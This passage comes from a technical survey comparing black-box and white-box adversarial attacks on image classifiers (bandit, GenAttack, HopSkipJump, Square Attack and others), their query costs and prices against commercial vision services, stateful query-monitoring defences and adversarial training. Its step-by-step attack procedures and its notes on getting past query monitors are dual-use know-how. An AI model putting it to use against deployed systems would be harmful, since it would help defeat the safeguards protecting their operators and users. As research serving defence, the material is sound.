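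### Only the top few scores

An untargeted attack can work with a single score. The correct label remains the top label until the attack succeeds, so even a service that returns only the top class and its probability provides the score that the bandit attack needs. However, the bandit attack's ℓ∞ probes can lie outside the perturbation budget. A probe may therefore be misclassified before any allowed image is, and the service would then no longer return the correct label's score.

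GenAttack is in a much worse position. A target class chosen at random from 1,000 is unlikely to be among the top five for the original image, so the attacker sees no fitness at all. Ilyas and colleagues solve this by starting from the other end, with an image that the model already assigns to the target class:

1. Clip every pixel value of that image to within 0.5 of the original image.
2. Estimate the gradient of the target's probability with NES, and take a PGD step that raises it.
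3. Reduce the allowed distance from the original by 0.001, as long as the target class stays among the visible ones.
4. If it would drop out, try smaller steps. If those fail too, widen the distance again and shrink it more slowly from then on.
5. Stop once the distance is within the budget and the target is the top label.

When the attacker could see only the top label and its probability, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 images on Inception v3, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. It took a median of 49,624 queries, 4.3 times as many as the NES attack needed with all the probabilities. Many of the extra queries are used to reduce the budget from 0.5 to 0.05. In steps of 0.001, this takes at least 450 rounds, or 22,500 queries at 50 per gradient. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, the earlier version of the work, reported 95.5% success with the top ten scores visible, but it gave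 a mean of 104,342 queries instead of a median, so the two results cannot be compared to tell how much the extra nine scores help.

The attack on Google's Cloud Vision service used the same method under harder conditions. The service published no list of its classes, the number of labels it returned varied from image to image, and the scores did not behave like probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph of a dog and produced an image that looks like a group of skiers, which the service still labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. They allowed a budget of 0.1, twice what they allowed for Inception v3.

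Attackers may not yet be making good use of partial scores. Suya and colleagues adapted methods from the full-score setting and improved on every earlier attack for top-k scores, but their results were still worse than those of the best attacks that see only a label. An attacker with partial scores can always ignore them and use a label-only attack, so this gap reflects the available methods rather than the value of the scores.

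### Only a label

When the service returns only a label, the bandit attack measures slopes of zero and all members of GenAttack's population have equal fitness, so neither attack can start. MI-FGSM is unaffected because it doesn't use the service's scores.

Ilyas and colleagues estimate a score from labels. They make 50 copies of the current image, add small random noise to each, and measure the fraction that the classifier still gives the target label. Near the boundary between classes, this fraction changes gradually, so it can replace the target's probability in the procedure above.

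| What the attacker sees | Images | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last step multiplies the median by 54, close to the 50 label queries that replace each score.

The Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*) uses only the model's predicted label, not its scores. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise, or a picture of the target class for a targeted attack. Each iteration moves the image in a random direction at a constant distance from the original image, then takes a small step towards the original, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The attack adjusts its step sizes so that about half of the constant-distance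 moves keep the wrong label, a sign that the decision boundary is nearly flat at that scale.

The Boundary Attack finds changes about as small as white-box attacks do if it runs until it stops improving. On ResNet-50, its median squared distance from the original image was less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack and a third larger than that of DeepFool, another gradient attack. But it averaged 1.2 million queries per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes and DeepFool took fewer than 50 passes in all. Brendel and colleagues say that far fewer queries are enough if the attacker only wants a change that people will not notice.

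The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected move. HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses every answer to estimate the direction of the gradient. It first finds a point on the boundary by binary search between the original and a wrongly labelled image. From there it sends B small random probes and computes

ĝ = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) · u

where φ is +1 if the probe gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the correct one. The image then moves along ĝ, deeper into the wrong class, and a new binary search towards the original brings it back to the boundary, usually at a shorter distance.

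One round of HopSkipJump on the three-pixel classifier can start from an all-black image, (0, 0, 0), which has a margin of −0.45 and so gets the wrong label. Binary search between it and the original, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), ends at (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), a Euclidean distance of 0.346 from the original. The four directions from the bandit example, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5), give φ values of −1, −1, −1 and +1, so the estimate is (−0.5, 0, 0). It points along the first pixel, which has the largest weight. The first step is as long as the current distance, which would take that pixel below 0, so the pixel stops at 0. Binary search from (0, 0.3, 0.3) then ends at about (0.333, 0.433, 0.433), at a distance of 0.191. The smallest distance that can flip this label is 0.131.

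At the decision boundary, a label is nearly as useful as a score for estimating the gradient. If the attacker knows only the signs of the slopes along k random directions, the estimate's cosine with the gradient is about √(2/π), or 80%, of the √(k/d) that exact slopes give. The attacker therefore needs only 1.57 times as many directions for the same accuracy. Label-only access is harder mainly because the attacker must find the boundary, return to it after every move, and start far from the original image.

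Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured how close each attack got to the original image for a given number of queries, on a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet images. The table gives median distances and omits the Boundary Attack under ℓ∞ because Brendel and colleagues designed it for Euclidean distance.

| Goal and norm | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
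| Untargeted, ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Targeted, ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Targeted, ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| Untargeted, ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Targeted, ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

An untargeted attack remains practical without scores. HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ perturbation falls to 0.05 somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. When the attack is targeted, the median is still 0.091 after 20,000 queries. The median NES attack with full scores met the 0.05 budget in fewer queries than that, though on a different network. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suspect that the targeted version of HopSkipJump can get trapped in a poor local minimum because it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class.

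### Limits, prices and monitoring

Price alone stops few of these attacks. At the rate of $2.40 per 1,000 queries that Ilyas and colleagues found in 2018, their median attack costs about $28 if the attacker sees all the probabilities, $119 with one score and $6,480 with only a label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reported in 2019 that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that speed the three attacks take 6 minutes, 28 minutes and 25 hours. The price and the rate limit are old and come from different providers, so these estimates give only orders of magnitude. Still, a limit would have to be far stricter to stop an attacker who sees scores and wants to fool a system once. Price and time are greater obstacles for an attacker who needs thousands of images.

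Monitoring is a more serious obstacle, because query attacks submit thousands of nearly identical copies of one image, which few ordinary users do. All of GenAttack's images lie within ε of the original, so at a budget of 0.05 no two of them differ by more than 0.1 in any pixel value. The two probes in a round of the bandit attack typically differ by about 0.002.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting attacks by this pattern. The defence is "stateful" because it keeps a record of earlier queries instead of judging each image alone. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes four parts of such a defence: the classifier, a method that reduces each image to a short description, a store of past descriptions and a similarity threshold. If a new query is too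 similar to a stored one, the service rejects it or bans the account.

The versions differ mainly in how they describe each query. Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained a neural network to produce the description and compared it with its nearest neighbours in the store. *Blacklight* (2020) uses hashes, short codes that a computer can compare quickly. The paper criticises the earlier design as too resource-intensive, because it needs a trained encoder for each kind of image, which had limited it to small datasets. It also faults the design for clearing its memory after every detection, which meant that it caught only a small share of an attack's queries in the paper's CIFAR-10 test. In published tests, Blacklight reduced the success of some strong query attacks to 0%.

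A threshold strict enough to catch attacks also catches some honest users. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar, such as frames from one video. If one harmless query in 10,000 triggers an alarm, a service with 10 million queries a day gets 1,000 false alarms a day. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) therefore uses the model's outputs as well as the images, since the outputs during an attack are correlated over time. Researchers have also designed attacks that get past similarity checks, so a success rate of 0% applies only to the attacks tested.

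This monitoring does not affect PGD on downloaded weights or MI-FGSM on a surrogate, because neither attack sends the target anything until the image is finished.

### Which assumptions hold for real systems

*How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), a study of black-box attacks under real-world conditions, calls white-box access unrealistic. That is fair for most closed systems but not for open-weight models, which anyone can download and attack with PGD. If a company deploys such a model unchanged, the attacker only has to learn the preprocessing to have everything in the first row of the access table. If the company has trained the model further, the public version is no longer the target, but it is probably a closer surrogate than an independently trained model.

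Commercial services usually return a few labels, often with scores, as Google's and Clarifai's did when researchers attacked them. This output meets the bandit attack's requirements fairly well but GenAttack's poorly. Because the labels overlap, the usual definition of success also does not apply. For example, an attack achieves little if it only replaces "skiing" with "ski" as the top label.

Recent tests on live services have been small, and they mostly used newer attacks than the four compared here:

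- *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) computed images on Inception v3 and submitted them to Baidu's cloud classifier. It counted both how often the original label lost first place and how often it left the top five. On each measure the new transfer attack beat the others by at least 5%, which on 60 images may be as few as three.
- *DP-TRAE* (2025) began with a perturbation from white-box models and refined it with a limited number of queries to Baidu's service. It changed the top three categories for 92% of 50 images, often before it had used all its queries.
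- *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports that its query attack fooled Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition with limited queries, but it shows examples instead of a success rate.
- *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tested a label-only attack with a low query budget on live services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. Its authors acknowledge that such tests may break the providers' terms of service.

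These tests make it hard to argue that a closed interface alone protects a model. They do not give a reliable success rate for attacks, because the samples are tiny and each paper chose its own images and definition of success. *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Brunner, 2022) describes an earlier series that supports the same conclusion, including examples in which pedestrians disappear from the output of services from Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai and Google.

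Commercial models may be harder to fool than research models. When Brendel and colleagues used the Boundary Attack on Clarifai's brand and celebrity recognisers, a few images needed only the tiny changes that work on ImageNet networks. Most needed a typical pixel change of roughly 3% to 10% of the full range, which left slightly visible noise in some of them.

Closed devices, such as a car's camera system or a face-recognition lock, tend to reveal only a decision. An attacker who owns one can query it free of charge and often unobserved. At 30 images a second, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes and 2.7 million take 25 hours, so label-only attacks are practical if the attacker can feed images in directly. Querying through the lens is harder because lighting and sensor noise alter every image. Sometimes the attacker cannot query at all. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware that has to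 pass a victim's detector on the first attempt. In the equivalent case for images, only a transfer attack such as MI-FGSM remains, and the attacker can neither test it on the target first nor try again if it fails.

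## How strong the attacks are when measured side by side

Researchers use at least five measures of an attack's strength:

- the success rate within a fixed perturbation budget;
- the size of the smallest change that still fools the model;
- the number of queries;
- the computing time;
- the success rate on a model the attacker has never touched.

An attack's ranking can depend on the measure. PGD fools Inception v3 far more often than a single gradient step does, but Lin and colleagues found that its images fool Inception v4 less often than the single step's do. The Boundary Attack finds very small changes but needs about a million queries per image. Ilyas and colleagues point out that an attacker has to train a surrogate only once, so this approach becomes more attractive as the number of images grows.

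Average query counts for successful attacks leave out the difficult images, so it is fairer to divide all queries, including those from failed runs, by the number of images fooled. In the bandit paper's ℓ∞ test on Inception v3, NES averaged 1,735 queries over its successful runs and the bandit attack 1,117, a ratio of 1.6. If every failed run used all 10,000 allowed queries, NES spent about 4,590 queries per fooled image and the bandit attack about 1,600, a ratio of 2.9.

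### Why the original figures do not form a ranking

The original papers tested the four attacks under very different conditions. The table shows the main ℓ∞ experiment for each.

| Attack | Target | Goal | Images | Budget | Query cap | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | CIFAR-10 networks | Untargeted | Test set | 8/255 | No queries | Accuracy under attack |
| MI-FGSM | ImageNet networks | Untargeted | 1,000 | 16/255 | No queries | Success on other networks |
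| Bandit attack | Inception v3 | Untargeted | 10,000 | Not stated | 10,000 | Mean queries |
| GenAttack | Inception v3 | Targeted | 100 | 0.05 | 1,000,000 | Median queries |

On Inception v3, the bandit attack is listed at 1,117 queries and GenAttack at 11,081. This tenfold difference doesn't measure their relative efficiency, because the two results also differ in every other relevant column.

An attack's strength probably depends most on whether it is targeted or untargeted. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks but 100,000 for targeted ones because, they explain, most targeted attacks would not have produced even one adversarial example with 10,000.

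The success rate depends on the query cap. GenAttack succeeded on all 100 images with a median of 11,081 queries, so a cap of 10,000 would have made it fail on about half of them. The average query count also depends on whether it is a mean or a median. If nine images take 1,000 queries each and a tenth image takes 100,000, the median is 1,000 and the mean is 10,900.

Ilyas and colleagues do not state the perturbation budgets for the main results in their bandit paper. They refer readers to an appendix for the experimental parameters, but it lists only attack settings, such as step sizes and tile widths. They give a budget of 0.05 for their one-step test of gradient signs and call 4.0 a typical ℓ2 limit. They may have used the same budgets for the main results.

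A failure rate is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget. Zheng and colleagues ran score-based attacks on a ResNet-50 with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. At 1/255, no attack succeeded on more than 31% of images. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images, and every other attack, including the bandit attack, succeeded on all of them.

Differences in image size also make attacks hard to compare. When Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet images to between 32 and 400 pixels wide, attacks succeeded less often on the smaller ones at the same budget. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' observation that many tiny changes add up in a large image. Results on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, therefore do not carry over to ImageNet.

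### What NES can settle as a common reference

GenAttack needed 25% fewer queries than NES in Alzantot and colleagues' test, and the bandit attack needed 59% fewer than NES on the images that NES solved. This indirect comparison suggests, but does not establish, that the bandit attack would beat GenAttack.

GenAttack did at least roughly as well as NES on targeted attacks, and the bandit attack was clearly better than NES on untargeted attacks against Inception v3. Using these results to compare GenAttack with the bandit attack requires assuming that the bandit attack's advantage over NES would be the same on GenAttack's task.

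NES would also have to perform consistently across papers, but it doesn't. The median that Alzantot and colleagues report for it is 28% higher than the one its creators report for the same goal, network and budget. The number of probes per step, the step size and the choice of images can all change the result, and tuning NES poorly makes any new attack look better by comparison.

### PGD, MI-FGSM, NES and the bandit attack on one network

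Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, directly tested the assumption about the bandit attack. They ran PGD, MI-FGSM, NES and the bandit attack as targeted attacks on the same Inception v3, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 250 ImageNet images. They tuned every attack by grid search, although the study was meant to promote their own attack.

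That attack adapts an optimisation method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. PGD takes a step and then projects the image back into the budget. The Frank-Wolfe attack instead finds the corner of the allowed box that looks best to a linear approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. For an untargeted attack on an original image x, the rule is

c = x + ε · sign(m)

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + γ(c − xᵗ)

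where m is a running average of gradients and γ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The new image is a weighted average of two allowed images, so it never leaves the box.

On the three-pixel image with a budget of 0.1, Frank-Wolfe moves toward the best corner, (0.4, 0.6, 0.4). With γ = 0.5, it covers half the remaining distance at each step, and the margin falls from 0.30 to 0.125, then 0.0375, then −0.006. It needs three steps where PGD needed two, but it changes each pixel by 0.0875 instead of 0.1, which is close to the smallest change that can flip this label, 0.086. Which attack is stronger here therefore depends on whether we count steps or measure the size of the change.

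With access to the weights of Inception v3, three of the four attacks succeeded on every image.

| Attack | Success | Mean gradient steps | Mean largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| PGD | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

PGD and MI-FGSM both reach a 100% success rate on an undefended network, but MI-FGSM needs about 40% fewer steps on a known model. On an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, it took 4.0 steps instead of 6.2. Dong and colleagues mainly promoted momentum as a way to fool models other than the one used to craft the attack.

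The query attacks could make at most 50,000 queries. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of their own attack, and the table shows the more successful one. The last column gives the mean over all images divided by the success rate.

| Attack | Success | Mean queries, successes | Mean queries, all images | Mean time | Queries per fooled image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 88.0% | 23,065 | 26,303 | 85 s | 29,900 |
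| Bandit attack | 72.0% | 18,295 | 27,173 | 149 s | 37,700 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 98.4% | 14,532 | 15,099 | 51 s | 15,300 |

The bandit attack used fewer queries than NES when it succeeded, but it failed more than twice as often and, counting failed attempts, used about a quarter more queries per fooled image. The gap was wider on MNIST, where it succeeded 86.1% of the time, against 96.8% for NES, and used nearly twice as many queries per fooled image. Its advantage on untargeted attacks therefore does not carry over to targeted ones, and the indirect comparison with GenAttack is not valid.

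Chen and colleagues plotted success against the number of queries. The bandit attack led at first, on easy images, but fell behind even NES on the hard ones. They suspect that its assumptions about the gradient are less accurate in targeted attacks. That may be true of the tiles, but memory of earlier gradient estimates still seems to help. The Frank-Wolfe attack, which did best, estimates gradients much as NES does and averages them over successive steps. Its average gives old estimates less and less weight, unlike the bandit attack's additive memory. The attack also updates the image differently, so the experiment does not show how much the averaging contributed.

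NES did worse here than in its original test, where it succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. If the median had been the same here, the slower half of the runs would have had to average more than 41,000 queries to produce the overall mean of 26,303. That is possible under a cap of 50,000 but unlikely, so the software or the tuning probably differed. The gap between NES and the bandit attack might change with other settings.

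The two tables also show how much harder the attack is without access to gradients. With the same goal, budget and network, NES sent about 3,000 queries for each gradient step PGD took, and still failed on 12% of the images.

Computing time depends on more than the number of queries. On MNIST, the bandit attack sent 1.6 times as many queries as NES but took 24 times as long, probably because a graphics processor can evaluate all the probes for one NES estimate together, while the bandit attack must finish each pair of queries before choosing the next. The same would apply to a remote service that accepts parallel requests. If each exchange takes a tenth of a second, 10,000 queries take 10 seconds in batches of 100 and more than 8 minutes in pairs.

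### PGD and GenAttack on the same networks

That study does not include GenAttack. *BreakingBED* (Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues, 2021) tested GenAttack alongside PGD to measure how compression affects a network's robustness. It used ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and versions compressed by several methods, such as deleting weights or restricting weights and activations to +1 and −1.

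Their ImageNet test of GenAttack separates the two goals unusually well because it reports both how many images kept their correct label and how many reached the target label. The figures below are for 200 generations with a population of six, or about 1,000 queries by GenAttack's counting method.

| Network | Accuracy before attack | Budget | Accuracy after attack | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
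| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 8 | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 12 | 13.2% | 17.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.0% | 8 | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| Binary ResNet-18 | 49.1% | 8 | 13.1% | 0.6% |

With the smaller budget, GenAttack made the ResNet-50 misclassify 54% of all images but produced the target label on only 13%. It made the binary network misclassify 36% and almost never produced the target label. The same run can therefore look strong or weak, depending on whether any wrong label counts as a success or only the target label does.

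PGD looks much stronger in this study. With a budget of 0.5 and five steps, it cut the ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.27%. If both budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale, PGD lowered accuracy further than GenAttack did with one sixteenth of the budget. However, Vemparala and colleagues do not say which scale they used for PGD, and their other results cast doubt on whether the attacks' budgets share a scale. On the ResNet-18, three steps of PGD with a budget of 0.1 left 10.3% accuracy, less than the 12.8% left by FGSM with a budget of 2. Extra steps help, but they probably don't make up for a budget twenty times smaller.

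The study is more informative about networks than about attacks, and how robust a network is depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, networks trained to imitate another network's outputs resisted PGD better than ordinary networks did. Under GenAttack, both kinds were vulnerable, and only the binary networks resisted. Vemparala and colleagues explain that training a network to imitate another inflates its confidence, which weakens the gradients that PGD relies on and GenAttack doesn't use.

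### BlackboxBench

BlackboxBench, the broadest of these comparisons, covers 16 attacks that read scores, 13 that read only labels and 30 transfer attacks. The score-based attacks include NES and the bandit attack, but not GenAttack or any other genetic algorithm. PGD and MI-FGSM appear as transfer attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks that query the target on 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 or an ℓ2 budget of 3.

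| Study | PGD | MI-FGSM | Bandit attack | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | With weights | With weights | Yes | No |
| Vemparala and colleagues | With weights | No | No | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | As a transfer attack | As a transfer attack | Yes | No |

Zheng and colleagues checked whether their sample was large enough by repeating the test on five random sets of 1,000 images. The order of the attacks stayed the same and the averages barely changed. But results for single images varied widely, even within one class. Some images resisted every attack or took very many queries, and plots of the network's decision boundaries suggest that these images lie far from any boundary. Results from smaller samples, such as GenAttack's 100 images and Chen and colleagues' 250, therefore depend more on which images were chosen.

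Among attacks that use the classifier's scores, the four that combine queries with a surrogate model, including MCG and PRGF, beat the rest at every perturbation budget tested. Among attacks that use only its labels, CISA, which also relies on a surrogate, did best under all four combinations of goal and norm.

The bandit attack may have been at a disadvantage. Zheng and colleagues used the settings recommended in each original paper wherever they could. For the bandit attack, those settings came from a grid search on Inception v3 with budgets the paper does not state, and its results on VGG16 had already shown that they do not suit every network. Retuning every attack for each network would be fairer, but it would measure performance that an attacker with few queries cannot achieve.

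For transfer attacks, the benchmark supports the idea behind MI-FGSM more than the original attack. SIA, which applies several different transformations to one image, was the best untargeted attack. The best targeted attack draws variants of the surrogate from a probability distribution. The researchers also combined attacks in pairs, and the strongest combination was SIA with Dong and colleagues' averaging of logits over several surrogates. This combination succeeded on an average of 78.5% of images across the target networks.

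A benchmark that gave every attack 50 steps of the same size would rank MI-FGSM too low. Zheng and colleagues found that MI-FGSM did best with ten steps and got worse with 50 or more. This seems to contradict Djilani and colleagues, who found that five times as many steps helped, but the step size may explain the difference. The original rule sets each step to ε/T, so taking more steps makes each one smaller, whereas Zheng and colleagues kept every step at 1/255. With smaller steps, their 50-step result came close to the ten-step result or exceeded it.

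### Vision transformers

Most of the original experiments used convolutional networks, which process an image with small filters. Zheng and colleagues also attacked ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They measured a network's resistance to attack by dividing the mean number of queries by the success rate.

By this measure, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 with most query attacks, so the advantage is not specific to transformers. It also does not hold over every older network, since Inception v3 was about as hard to attack as the modern networks, and sometimes harder, with several attacks, including the bandit attack.

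Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to smoother decision boundaries. They drew the boundaries in a plane through three random images, and those of ResNet-50 and VGG-19 looked more fragmented. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because one plane is a tiny part of a space with more than 100,000 dimensions.

Transformers gave no protection against an attacker who had the weights. Researchers tested 12 undefended networks from four families, two convolutional and two transformer, attacking each with adversarial images computed on every network, including itself, for a total of 144 pairs. No network withstood attacks computed on itself. Adversarial images also transferred well between networks of the same family, such as small and large versions of ViT.

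Between families, the type of network predicted transfer poorly. Adversarial images transferred well between ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and Swin, which is a transformer. An attacker who knows only that the target is a transformer therefore can't assume that another transformer is the best surrogate. Zheng and colleagues propose comparing the perturbations that fool each network, and found that pairs with similar perturbations had higher transfer rates. Measuring this similarity for an unknown target requires queries, so it doesn't help an attacker who relies on transfer alone.

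### Square Attack and the standing of the older query attacks

Square Attack, from 2020, needs the same access as the bandit attack but does not estimate the gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it starts from a striped image, as QuEry Attack does. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour channel inside it by +ε or −ε from the original, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the attack goes on, so later changes refine the earlier, larger ones.

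On the three-pixel image, with a budget of 0.1 and one-pixel patches, the attack might start at (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), where the margin is 0.35. Lowering the second pixel to 0.4 raises the margin to 0.55, so the attack rejects the change. Lowering the first pixel to 0.4 reduces the margin to −0.05, so the label flips on the third query.

Every image Square Attack tries is a corner of the allowed box, except at pixels near black or white. This loses nothing on a linear classifier, where the best image is always a corner. It also makes better use of each query than NES does, because each image uses the whole perturbation budget and could itself be the adversarial example, while NES sends probes with tiny changes that only measure a slope.

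In BlackboxBench, Square Attack did best among the five random-search attacks, and SignHunter did best among the six that estimate gradients, which include the bandit attack. Zheng and colleagues also list Square Attack and SignHunter among the attacks that still perform well at small budgets, but not the bandit attack or NES. In Lapid and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, Square Attack needed a median of 263 queries, while the mean originally reported for the bandit attack was 1,117. This is weaker evidence because it compares a median with a mean and the bandit attack's budget is unknown.

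The attacks in BlackboxBench date from 2017 to 2023, so its ranking doesn't show which score-based attack leads in 2026. Papers on newer attacks report large gains over NES. The consensus-based method from 2025, for example, needed about a ninth as many queries as NES for untargeted attacks on Inception v3. But this result doesn't show whether the method is stronger than MCG or Square Attack, for the same reason that comparisons with NES could not rank the bandit attack against GenAttack.

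The bandit attack now serves mainly as a baseline. It still works on undefended networks when any wrong label will do and the budget is large, but other attacks with the same access do better, and it does poorly on targeted attacks. PRGF, one of the two best score-based attacks in BlackboxBench, still uses the bandit attack's idea of adding prior knowledge to a gradient estimate, but takes that knowledge from a surrogate model.

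GenAttack's relative strength is harder to judge because it appears in fewer direct comparisons. It far outperformed ZOO, but so have later attacks, and its lead over NES was small or uncertain. Unless a direct test shows otherwise, it is also best treated as a baseline, mainly for targeted attacks, because Alzantot and colleagues designed it for them.

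## How the four attacks fare against defended models

Most of the comparisons so far used networks trained only to be accurate. A defence can lower an attack's success rate by leaving fewer adversarial examples within the budget, or by making them harder for a particular attack to find without removing them. Both can produce the same low success rate, but only the first also protects against a different attack.

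### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ is the network's weights and E is the average over images. The attacker solves the inner problem, and the defender solves the outer one. If training brought the worst-case loss close to zero, hardly any allowed perturbation could fool the network, whichever attack produced it.

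Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network. For each batch of training images, Mądry and colleagues run PGD from a random start, treat the result as the inner maximum and update the weights on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions if PGD finds the true maximum. Real networks meet neither condition, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training. Running seven PGD steps before every update takes about eight times as much computation as standard training.

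The three-pixel classifier illustrates one such update. Within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the worst image is (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), with a margin of −0.05. A training step at that image with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights from (2, −1, 0.5) to about (2.02, −0.97, 0.52) and the constant from −0.45 to about −0.40. The worst margin rises to 0.04, so the attack now fails. But about 60% of that gain comes from the increase in the constant, which shifts the classifier towards this class on every image and so makes images of the other class easier to attack.

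A real network has to resist attacks on all classes at once, which takes more capacity than ordinary classification. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image. Robustness also depends on the attack used in training. Networks trained on FGSM images with a large perturbation budget learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD.

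### The 2017 CIFAR-10 model and its successors

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. The table shows its accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255 for each network the attacker used to compute the adversarial images.

| Network used to compute the images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The defended network itself | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| A separate copy with the same adversarial training | 67.0% | 64.2% |
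| A copy trained on ordinary images | 85.6% | 86.0% |

PGD with 20 steps and access to the weights lowered the defended network's accuracy to 45.8%. PGD examples transferred from an undefended copy with the same architecture lowered it by only about one percentage point. An attacker without the weights therefore needs a surrogate with a similar defence. MI-FGSM transfers better than PGD, so it may lower accuracy more than PGD did in these tests.

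The 2017 result has held up well. RobustBench, the public ranking of defended models, lists the network's accuracy under AutoAttack as 44.04%, less than two points below the original figure. An ordinary network listed there scores 94.78% on unmodified images and 0.00% under attack.

Later models are much more robust. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the 98 models, dating from 2018 to 2024, in the CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. The leader, a large network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, has 93.6% accuracy without an attack and 75.28% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack thus succeeds on about 20% of the images that this network normally labels correctly, compared with about 49% for the 2017 model. Robustness is lower on larger tasks. The 30 ranked ImageNet models average 46.7% accuracy under attack, even at half the budget, 4/255.

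The leading model's accuracy is three points higher under PGD alone than under AutoAttack. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the modification applied to this model after training, reports 78.21% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD. Without the modification, the model's accuracy under the same attack was 76.36%.

Robust models also make more mistakes on unmodified images. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel found a published result for an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, and the robust versions were on average 7.9 points less accurate. Mądry and colleagues' network has the same gap, with 87.3% accuracy compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. The protection is also specific to the perturbation budget used in training. Durgule's network, trained at 0.1, failed on most images at 0.2.

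### When gradients mislead the attacker

Gradient masking can make PGD fail although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design causes this problem. They found three causes and a way round each:

- Some defences include an operation such as rounding, whose gradient is zero or undefined. The attacker runs the defence unchanged in the forward pass but replaces the operation with a similar smooth function in the backward pass. The paper calls this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
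- Some defences are random, so a single gradient describes only one draw of the randomness. The attacker averages the gradients from several draws.
- Some defences run a long optimisation loop on the image before classifying it, and gradients passed back through the loop vanish or explode. The attacker searches only among images that the loop leaves unchanged.

Suppose the three-pixel classifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before it computes the margin. The gradient through the rounding is zero, so PGD doesn't move. With BPDA, the attacker treats rounding as if it changed nothing and follows the classifier's usual gradient. The first step of 0.04 leaves the rounded values unchanged, but the attacker still has a gradient to follow. The second step of 0.04 reaches (0.42, 0.58, 0.42), which rounds to (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) and flips the label.

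Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which claimed to resist attackers who have the model's weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The table gives each defence's accuracy under the strongest attack in its own paper and under the new attacks.

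| Defence | Original evaluation | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |
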